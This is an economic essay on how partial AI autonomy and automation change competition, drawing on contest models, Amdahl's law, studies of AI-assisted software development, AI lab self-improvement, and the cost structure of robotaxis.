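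Decisiveness is different from an advantage that belongs to one role. A defender, for example, may be likely to win against an attacker of equal strength. Jia and Skaperdas represent this by multiplying one side's term in the formula by a constant, which leaves *r* unchanged. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of cybersecurity, compares how much each extra unit of AI helps an attacker with how much it helps a defender. If AI favoured attackers everywhere, it could make striking first more attractive, which would be a change in timing.

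The size of the prize is also separate from the rules. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries, with one parameter for technological uncertainty, which affects how reliably the frontrunner wins, and another for how much better off the winner is than the loser. A larger prize gives both countries a reason to try harder, but it doesn't make a country with a given lead more likely to win.

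Decisiveness matters more when contests repeat, because the winner of one round often enters the next with more resources. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) concludes that one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, published during the First World War, show how technology can affect what the winner has left. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) explains that when soldiers can concentrate their fire on visible enemies, relative strength depends on the square of the numbers on each side. When they can't, for instance because the enemy is hidden, it depends on the numbers themselves. Suppose 110 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the finish. The larger force wins either way, but it has about 46 survivors if both sides can concentrate their fire and only 10 if neither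 can.

The formula is much more useful for defining a change in the rules than for measuring one. Jia and Skaperdas note that few researchers have estimated such functions from real conflicts. In the main set of battle data, historians scored each army's morale and leadership already knowing who had won. In other fields, researchers have struggled to tell rival formulas apart.

Hirshleifer also doubts that ratios are always the right measure. Tullock's formula treats 11 soldiers against 10 the same as 1,100 against 1,000, and it implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything if its rival commits anything. Hirshleifer's alternative uses the difference between the two strengths, with a parameter *k* in place of *r*. Either formula is enough for the decisiveness test, because both separate a side's strength from how much a lead improves its chances. In practice, the test will usually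 rest on indirect signs, such as whether slightly stronger competitors have begun to win much more often.

### How partial autonomy could change a contest

Partial autonomy could pass these tests in at least five ways. A machine that acts without waiting for approval can finish its move before a rival's staff can reply, which changes the timing. Where the first to act takes the whole prize, as in some high-speed trading, this speed also makes a small lead more decisive. If one person can run many machines, trained people may stop being the scarce input, and the supply of machines may matter more. A machine that keeps working after it loses its communication link makes jamming less useful, so opponents need another defence, which may be scarcer. Software that does the hardest part of a job lowers the skill needed to compete, so people who could not have trained or hired experts can enter.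 Finally, someone who sets a machine to respond automatically, and cannot call it back, has chosen a reply before the opponent moves, which changes the order of the moves.

None of these routes requires full autonomy, but they depend on automating different steps. Having a person approve every action removes most of the gain in speed, but the reduced need for skill can still matter, because a beginner can give the approval. The automatic response works as a commitment only if people are not involved at the moment of response, though they may have made every other decision.

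### What if every competitor copies it?

The strongest general doubt is that rivals copy useful technologies, and the advantages then cancel out. CNAS gives two nineteenth-century examples. French inventors developed exploding shells, but the British and others adopted them faster and used them more effectively. Other countries also found it fairly easy to imitate the railways that had helped Germany defeat France. In Tullock's formula, doubling both *x* and *y* leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged.

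Some battle statistics fit this view. Jia and Skaperdas describe a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600, which found that better leadership raised the attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points, while an advantage in technology had no clear effect. One would expect this if armies usually faced opponents with similar weapons, but the data have weaknesses, so they support the view only modestly.

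A second reason for doubt is that past general-purpose technologies changed competition slowly, as people reorganised their work around them. Factory owners first used electricity as a direct substitute for a central source of mechanical power. Pruet and colleagues think people may now be at a similar stage with AI. This doubt seems to apply especially to partial autonomy, because it often means putting a machine into one step of a process designed for people.

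The copying argument is a good reason to distrust claims that rest on one competitor's current lead. But a contest can change for everyone even if nobody keeps a lead. Oil became a key element of national power because so many armed forces adopted the engine. If only one country had used engines, its rivals would have needed much less oil. We can therefore test for a change in the rules by imagining that every competitor has the technology and uses it equally well. If the contest would then be the same as before, the technology was only a better move under the existing rules.

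A change in decisiveness can leave both sides worse off without giving either a lead. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and strength is simply what each spends. Each keeps spending until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of extra chance. From Hirshleifer's equations it follows that, for *r* up to 2, each spends *rV*/4. If the prize is worth $100 million and *r* is 1, each spends $25 million, has an even chance of winning, and comes out $25 million ahead on average. If *r* rises to 2, each spends $50 million, still has an even chance, and on average gains nothing. (Above 2 this formula fails, because each side would be spending more than its even chance is worth.)

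Under Hirshleifer's alternative formula, a technology can start a fight even when both sides have it. When the prize is worth 100 and *k* is 0.04, two unarmed rivals have no reason to arm. If *k* rises above that, each would gain by arming against an unarmed opponent, so the peace no longer holds. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, works this model out in full and finds that the result is peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the parameters. He identifies advances in weaponry as an important cause of conflict and, less often, of its end. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models how a shift in the balance between attack and defence changes the welfare of states in peace and in war. These models show that copying a rival's technology is not enough to keep a contest the same, but they don't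 establish whether partial autonomy raises *r* or *k* in any real contest.

Slow reorganisation can delay a change in the rules, which makes early evidence hard to interpret. If a firm puts a machine into one step of an old process and gains little, the rules may still change once its rivals redesign the whole process. If it gains a lot, it may only have been better than its rivals at adopting the machine.

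## How much is gained when machines do most of a job and people do the rest?

If a machine takes over nine tenths of a job and a person does the rest, the job can become at most ten times faster, however fast the machine is. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program when part of it has to run one step at a time. The limit is one reason a firm can gain little from adding an excellent machine to an old process.

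To derive the law, take a job that lasts one hour, and let a machine do a share *p* of it *s* times as fast as the person did. The person's part still takes 1 − *p* hours, and the machine's part now takes *p*/*s* hours. The whole job therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a machine does 90% of a one-hour job (*p* = 0.9) at 20 times a person's speed (*s* = 20), the person works for 6 minutes and the machine for 2.7, so the job is done 6.9 times as fast as before. Even with an infinitely fast machine, the job would still take 6 minutes.

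| Share of the time automated | Speedup if the machine is 20 times as fast | Speedup if the machine is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | No limit |

Once the machine is fast, shrinking the human part of the job saves more time than speeding up the machine. In the 90 percent case, doubling the machine's speed raises the speedup from 6.9 to 8.2, while giving it half of the person's remaining work raises the speedup to 10.3. Adding human work reduces the speedup, which falls from 6.9 to 4.1 if the person has to spend another 6 minutes checking what the machine did.

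*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where one operator ran a machine that dips circuit boards, soldered motor cables by hand and inspected the finished motors. This stage took about 319 seconds per motor. When a robot took over the soldering, the stage's estimated output rose by 81 to 99 percent. But a motor needs almost 3,200 seconds of work from start to finish, so the factory's output would rise by only about 5 percent. Even if the stage took no time, the gain would be 11 percent. The robot was reliable, with two failures in 324 operations, and each repair took about 47 seconds.

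### When people do the remaining work better

Amdahl's law treats the remaining human work as fixed. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead models a worker who does the remaining tasks better because a machine has taken over the others. The O-ring was the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the name for production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. The qualities of the tasks are multiplied together in such work, so the output is zero if the quality of any task is zero.

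Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the formula. A worker with *h* hours divides them evenly among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the worker's productivity *a* times the hours spent on it. A machine does any task at a fixed quality *θ*. If the firm automates *k* of the tasks but not all of them, output is

θ^k × (ah / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has three tasks and three units of attention, where quality equals attention and the machine's quality is 0.8. With no machine, output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the machine does one task, the worker can give each of the other two 1.5 units, and output is 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.8. If it does two, output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92. If it does all three, output falls to 0.51. The machine is worse at every task than the worker was without it, yet output nearly doubles when it does two of them, because the worker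 can concentrate on the third. Full automation produces more than partial automation here only if the machine's quality is above 3, the quality the worker reaches by giving a single task full attention.

A firm also cares about wages. If a unit of output sells for $100, keeping the worker on the third task adds about $141 of output. Replacing the worker with a third machine would be more profitable only if the wage exceeded the machine's rent by more than $141.

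These results depend on how much extra attention improves the work. The table repeats the calculation under two less favourable assumptions. In the middle column, quality rises with the square root of attention, so tripling the attention raises quality by only 73 percent. In the last column, extra attention does not improve quality.

| Tasks automated | Quality equals attention | Quality is the square root of attention | Extra attention doesn't help |
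|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.11 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The first column probably suits only some jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can put more care into strategy. But a cashier with twice as long per customer will hardly give change more accurately. In that kind of work, a slightly inferior machine makes the product worse, and the firm gains only if it saves enough on wages or serves more customers.

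Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all. This happens in the three-task case if the machine's quality is 2 and renting it costs 5 units of output per task. Before wages, the firm nets 1 unit with no machines. If it automates one task, it produces 4.5 units and pays 5 in rent, so it loses half a unit. If it automates two, it produces 12, pays 10 and nets 2. A manager who tried the machine on only one task would therefore reject it.

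By the same formula, partial automation can make better staff less decisive and better machines more so. If one firm's workers are 10 percent better than its rival's at every task, the firm produces 33 percent more when people do all three tasks, but only 10 percent more once both firms have automated two tasks with the same machine. If the workers are equally good and one firm's machine is 10 percent better, that firm produces 21 percent more. That lead lasts only while rivals can't rent the same machine.

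Automating the last task in a job is often worth the most, because only then does the firm stop paying the wage. Imas expects employers to try harder to automate truck driving, which has few core tasks, than management consulting, which has at least seven or eight. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that automating 75 percent of a radiologist's tasks can raise radiologists' pay, while automating all of an Uber driver's tasks lowers drivers' pay. In the model of the whole economy in *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec 2021), demand for human work likewise rises while people still do essential steps and falls once machines can do them all.

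### Weak links in a whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea of a bottleneck to economic growth. It calls a task a weak link if it limits total output however well machines do everything else. How much the task limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti use a *σ* of 0.3.

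If tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent if *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of GDP. Making all of that work unlimited and free would raise GDP by a little under 20 percent if *σ* is 0.3, 50 percent if it is 0.5, and nearly 240 percent if it is 0.75. The gain depends heavily on *σ*, which economists can't observe directly.

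The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in the work they were doing before. If machines did all the computer work, and the people who used to do it all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of nearly 50 percent instead of 20 percent. That is generous, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI and growth, makes the general point that bottlenecks weaken when workers move quickly to tasks that machines can't yet do.

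Jones and Tonetti argue that, historically, giving machines more tasks has mattered more than improving them at the tasks they already had. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The measurement is rough because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated and when. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum figure for how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

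Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in two ways. In the first, machines go on improving as they have in US private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If machines can eventually do every essential task, growth in the model speeds up without limit and income becomes infinite before 2060, which could not happen in a real economy. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

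Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. If every firm has unlimited software, firms will compete for whatever is still scarce, and whoever owns it can charge for it. Who makes money from software could therefore change completely even if the whole economy gains only 2 percent.

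Some critics think that machines will take over the weak links much sooner. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. (By the blogger's account, the fastest path in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches 13 percent.) The blogger thinks people may still do a few things, such as professional sport, but growth won't depend on those activities. It is true that once people no longer do the essential tasks, the slow improvement of human work no longer limits growth. Jones and Tonetti's data also end in 2023 at the latest, so they miss most of the recent progress in AI. But the blogger's date for capable robots rests partly on METR's time horizons, which come from software tasks that a program can check and so are weak evidence about physical work such as rewiring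 a building.

Growth theory doesn't settle the question. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents a model where growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data each task generates. In that model, the last tasks are always automated slowly, even if the economy ends up fully automated, and each halving of the human share takes longer than the one before.

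Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as helping every task, when companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottleneck. He adds that people and machines often do a task together, so a better machine may also speed up the person at the bottleneck. Coey doesn't offer a rival model, and the historical record already includes a century of firms trying to fix their bottlenecks. But the objection is stronger for a single firm than for an economy, since a manager can often see which step causes the delay and redesign the process around it. The essayist Gwern, in the *‘tech economics’ directory* of his website, blames the slow payoff from automation so far on a lack of such redesign.

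### Removing the check between two machine steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how much redesigning work can matter even when the machines stay the same. They treat production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also have AI do several steps in a row with a single human check at the end, which they call a chain.

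In one example, a data scientist defines a question, gathers data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps while the data scientist checks only the report. If AI also did an earlier step, the data scientist would still have only one report to check, but each attempt would be more likely to fail.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at the analysis and 90 percent at the report, that one check of both takes 15 minutes, and that each failure means another run and another check. The data scientist then spends an average of 18.5 minutes checking and 20 minutes gathering the data by hand, for a total of 38.5 minutes. Now suppose AI can also gather the data, but succeeds only 60 percent of the time. If that step had its own check, it would take an average of 25 minutes of human time, more than the 20 it takes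 by hand. But if AI does all three steps and the data scientist checks only the final result, the total falls to about 31 minutes, so the firm should give AI the data gathering even though the person does that step better.

Improvements in AI can also seem useless for a long time and then change the whole job. In this example, improving the AI's data gathering saves no time until its success rate reaches 48 percent. At that point the firm takes data gathering out of the data scientist's job, and each later improvement saves time. At 90 percent, they spend about 21 minutes in total.

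The time from start to finish can fall even more abruptly. If two machine steps take a minute each, and a busy reviewer takes three hours to get to each result, the work takes just over six hours. Removing the review between the two steps cuts that to just over three, although neither machine has improved. That could decide who wins a contest in which the first to finish wins.

*Workflows and Automation* gives a second reason for jumps in output. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. For example, reading the raw data may help an analyst interpret it. When a firm can automate only the first few tasks in such a group, workers may keep doing them by hand to stay good at the others, so output hardly changes. Once machines can do the rest of the group too, workers no longer need that practice, and output can jump.

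Demirer and colleagues tested the chain model by combining a US database of occupational tasks with records of what people use Anthropic's AI for. They found that AI does neighbouring steps more often than chance would predict. Occupations in which the steps suited to AI are scattered through the day use it for fewer of those steps. When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to do the step in occupations where it already does the neighbouring ones. These findings fit the model, but a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and the usage records come from one company. The study also doesn't show that firms gained as much from chaining as the model predicts.

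Much of the gain depends on how good the final check is. A report based on the wrong data can still be well written, and if the reviewer misses the mistake, the firm has saved time by accepting worse work.

### When partial automation is the cheapest choice

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that improving a machine until nobody has to check or finish its work often costs more than it saves. As developers train an AI with more data and computing power, its accuracy rises by less and less, so the last few percentage points can cost far more than all the earlier ones. The labour saved doesn't grow in the same way, since in the paper's economic model it is roughly proportional to the uncertainty the AI removes for the person who finishes the task. A system that narrows forty possible diagnoses to three, for example, leaves a radiologist much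 less to decide.

The firm chooses the accuracy that minimizes the total of wages and AI costs. The table uses invented figures for a task that costs $100,000 a year in wages, 80 percent of which pays for looking at images. The last column assumes ten firms split the cost of one system equally.

| Visual work automated | Wages still paid | Cost of the AI system | Total for a firm on its own | Total if ten firms share |
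|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Half | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $61,000 |
| 90% | $28,000 | $30,000 | $58,000 | $31,000 |
| All | $20,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 | $29,000 |

A firm on its own should automate 90 percent of the visual work and keep people for the hard cases. If ten firms share the system, automating all of the visual work becomes the cheapest option, though people still do the part of the task that doesn't involve images.

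To put figures into the model, Li and colleagues identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that computer vision could take over at least in part. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate the work had to be, used GPT-4o to break the tasks into smaller visual decisions, and estimated the cost of accuracy from experiments in training vision models. When each firm builds its own system, it is worth automating work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. That share rises sharply when one supplier serves the whole economy.

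Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their reasoning about the rising cost of accuracy is convincing, but their claim about the long run is less secure, because their model takes wages and the prices of computing and data as given, and their results show that sharing a system favours higher rates of automation. In *AI and Scale* (2026), a related model of computer vision in which computing gets cheaper, automation reaches 23 percent of US firms, employing 60 percent of workers, by 2035. This suggests that large firms would automate first, because they can spread the fixed costs over more work.

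The 11 percent figure applies only to computer vision. Li and colleagues expect the same mechanism to hold for language models, which also improve more slowly as they approach perfect accuracy. But a language model's developer pays for much of that accuracy once and sells it to millions of customers, so the case in which firms share a system is probably the better guide. The model also counts only the labour that AI saves. It leaves out any gains from working faster or better than a person could, so a firm that loses sales while its staff review each decision might choose full automation even where partial automation is cheaper.

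## Has partial autonomy changed competition between firms?

Partial autonomy has made some firms much more productive, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed which firms win. The best data come from software, where AI agents write much of the code while people decide what to build, check the work and release the product. AI laboratories and robotaxi companies are the most likely exceptions, because a laboratory can use its product to build the next one and a robotaxi company can stop paying a driver for every car.

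### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes that have been checked and added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

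AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had meanwhile stayed the same. Their main estimate is that, by April 2026, AI had raised a developer's output by 46 percent. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used the tools and kept rising with use. But developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so busier people may simply have used them more. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14 to 18 percent, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

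The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by having software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more common but is little evidence of whether the code will become harder to maintain over several years.

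None of this shows that the company gained on its rivals. He and colleagues had no data on its sales, prices or customers. If its competitors did the same, it could have doubled its output and still lost ground. The company also had unusually good conditions, with no limit on developers' spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

One of their results does bear on market entry. AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. If that holds elsewhere, a start-up with no old code could gain more from agents than an established firm like this one, whose product dates from 2012. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and established firms can start new repositories too.

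### More code and more apps, but no more users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, cover far more developers and follow the work further towards the customer. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers from GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with developers who had not adopted the tool at the time would have been less reliable, because many of those developers were using other AI tools privately.

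The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. A commit is a set of changes that a developer records together, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
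| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, because people still had to review, test and launch the software. Demirer and his co-authors estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the code and the human effort at each later step is about 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. But the bottleneck may be moving, because agents seem to help with later steps too. They raised the number of pull requests by more than their effect on code alone would predict. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the agents that work alone cannot release software directly, so the study has no estimate of their effect on releases.

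Demirer and colleagues also studied new apps in app stores. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google's store, the monthly number had been falling for years, but it recovered from about 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 by the middle of 2026. The researchers measured the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, using the number of ratings as a proxy for iPhone apps. Total use did not rise on either store, so average use per new app fell as the number of new apps grew.

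It has therefore become easier to write an app but not to find users for it. In January 2025, about 79 percent of new iPhone apps already got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months, and that share has since risen to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and the study cannot show which. It also does not cover software that firms write for their own use or sell to other firms. It could miss an important kind of advantage as well, because it would not count an established firm's use of agents to improve an existing app.

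### Adoption without much profit

If partial autonomy gave firms a large advantage, it might show up in their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, covered 1,719 people's views of AI in their organisations. Among companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent were using agents beyond the pilot stage in some part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share among smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of all respondents thought AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as the year before, although 80 percent said it had made them personally more productive.

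The US Census Bureau asks a broader question, whether a business uses AI at all, and it surveys many more small firms. The share that said yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. So most American firms still reported no use of AI, and their rivals had not yet forced them to adopt it.

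Profits can stay flat even when AI is useful, because competition can pass the gains on to customers. Suppose a firm sells a product for $100 that costs it $90 to make, and an agent cuts the cost to $80. If only this firm has the agent, its profit doubles from $10 to $20. If every firm has it and the price falls to $90, profit returns to $10 and customers save $10. A firm without the agent would then make nothing, so every firm would need it to stay profitable, even though none would earn more than before.

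That explanation requires productivity to have risen, and most executives don't think it has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Executives may be poor judges of this, and capable agents weren't available for much of that period. Even so, the likelier reason for flat profits is that bottlenecks elsewhere in the firm still hold back most of the gains. About 6 percent of McKinsey's respondents credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and call its effect significant. Their firms redesign processes around AI more often than others do, though well-managed firms may be better both at redesigning processes and at profiting from AI.

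### Can an AI laboratory's lead feed on itself?

An AI laboratory differs from other software companies because better agents can help it build better agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems scored about 20 percent in 2024 on a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce published papers' results from the papers' code and data, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of it. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

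Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. In its August risk report, the company judged that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's later estimate of a rough doubling applies to well-defined tasks and is very uncertain. If people still do most of the work, the speedup should be modest. Even if the 26 percent took no human time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company, as it did at the firm that He and colleagues studied.

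Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep speeding up without any more researchers or computing power. Their calculation has three steps:

1. In recent years, laboratories have roughly tripled their research inputs each year, and the efficiency of their algorithms has also roughly tripled each year. To triple efficiency, then, they need about three times the research effort.
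2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
3. The feedback sustains itself only if those seven points make research about three times as productive, which works out at roughly 15 percent for each point.

One estimate puts the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point of model score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive.

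The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. If the true gain was only twofold, each point was worth about 4 percent. But 9 percent may be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over the whole period. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain and the first eight none, each recent point would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so their calculation gives little assurance about the next few years.

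The threshold determines whether followers tend to catch up with the leader or fall further behind. Below it, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so if two laboratories have the same resources, the one that is behind grows faster. Above it, the leader grows faster, and a small lead becomes a large one. Crossing the threshold would therefore change the decisiveness of competition, and this could happen while people still did part of the research.

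No such gap was visible in March 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on votes by people who compare models with each other. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time, and to a model from DeepSeek, which had 1,424 points, about 61 percent of the time. The ratings could fail to show a gap, because they depend on which answers people like and a laboratory could keep its best research agent to itself.

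A shortage of computing power could also stop the feedback. Both human and AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to work other than the final training of its models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. As agents do more of the research, a laboratory needs more chips for each researcher, which makes entry harder for a group with good ideas and little money. A laboratory with paying customers has a second source of feedback, because better models bring in revenue that it can spend on more chips.

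### What changes when the driver leaves the car

A taxi company whose cars have only driver assistance still pays a person for every hour each car is on the road. A driverless car still needs people to help when it gets stuck, but one helper can serve many cars. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one helper for every 43 cars. Fewer than 43 cars are on the road for each helper, since some are always charging or parked.

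The table shows the cost of this labour if drivers and helpers each cost an invented $25 an hour.

| Arrangement | Labour cost per car per hour |
|---|---|
| A driver in every car, with or without driver assistance | $25.00 |
| One remote helper for 5 cars | $5.00 |
| One remote helper for 43 cars | $0.58 |
| No helpers | $0 |

Most of the saving comes as soon as one person can look after several cars. Going from one car per person to five saves $20 per car per hour, while removing the last helper at Waymo's ratio saves only 58 cents. A robotaxi company can therefore greatly reduce its labour costs with partly autonomous cars, and has little financial reason to pursue full autonomy in the strict sense. Driver assistance, by contrast, may prevent crashes or make the work less tiring, but the company still pays the driver's full wage.

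At $25 an hour, a car that works ten hours a day saves about $91,000 a year in drivers' wages. Not all of this becomes profit, because the company has to pay for remote helpers, the car and its sensors, cleaning, charging, repairs, and staff who can fetch a stranded vehicle. On ordinary ride-hailing services, many drivers supply their own cars, so a company can grow without buying vehicles. Robotaxis remove the need to recruit drivers but require a great deal of capital, software that few companies have, and permission from each place where they operate. By the scarcity test, this shift from drivers to capital, software and permission is a real change in the rules. It also mostly makes entry harder, since a person with a car and a licence can start driving for Uber within weeks but cannot start a robotaxi service.

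Ride-hailing companies have responded by offering self-driving car companies access to their customers. Uber sold its self-driving unit after the fatal crash in Tempe, and in 2025 it began offering Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta. It has also signed agreements with several of Waymo's rivals, so it depends less on any one supplier. Lyft agreed to look after Waymo's fleet in Nashville. But Waymo sells rides through its own app in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it competes with Uber there while supplying it in Austin and Atlanta. How Uber and Waymo divide the money will depend on whether riders would switch apps to get Waymo's cars, and on how many other companies can supply cars that work as well.

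### Small firms and the owners of what stays scarce

Cheap agents help small firms, which cannot afford large teams, to build apps, as the surge in new apps shows. The tools cost much less than a salary, though the price isn't trivial. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main coding agent reached $856 per developer a month in April 2026, or about $10,000 a year. But in McKinsey's survey, large firms are pulling ahead in the use of agents. They can spread the cost of redesigning a process over more work, and they already have the customers that new apps fail to reach.

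It is also unclear whether agents make expert programmers less scarce. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers, with data up to the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones gained most. A later study by He and colleagues, with data up to April 2026, found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. The largest proportional gain was among managers, many of whom had written little code before. Agents may have become more useful to people with less practice between the two studies, but the later study is weak evidence for that because it covers only one company.

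Software vendors may face the most direct change in who can compete with them. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. These vendors are competing with their own customers, who need no users beyond their own staff but do have to maintain what they build. The survey doesn't show how large the in-house products were or whether they lasted. A vendor should be safer if its product depends on data that only it holds, or connects many firms with one another, than if its main asset was the code.

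## What happened in markets where machines trade and set prices?

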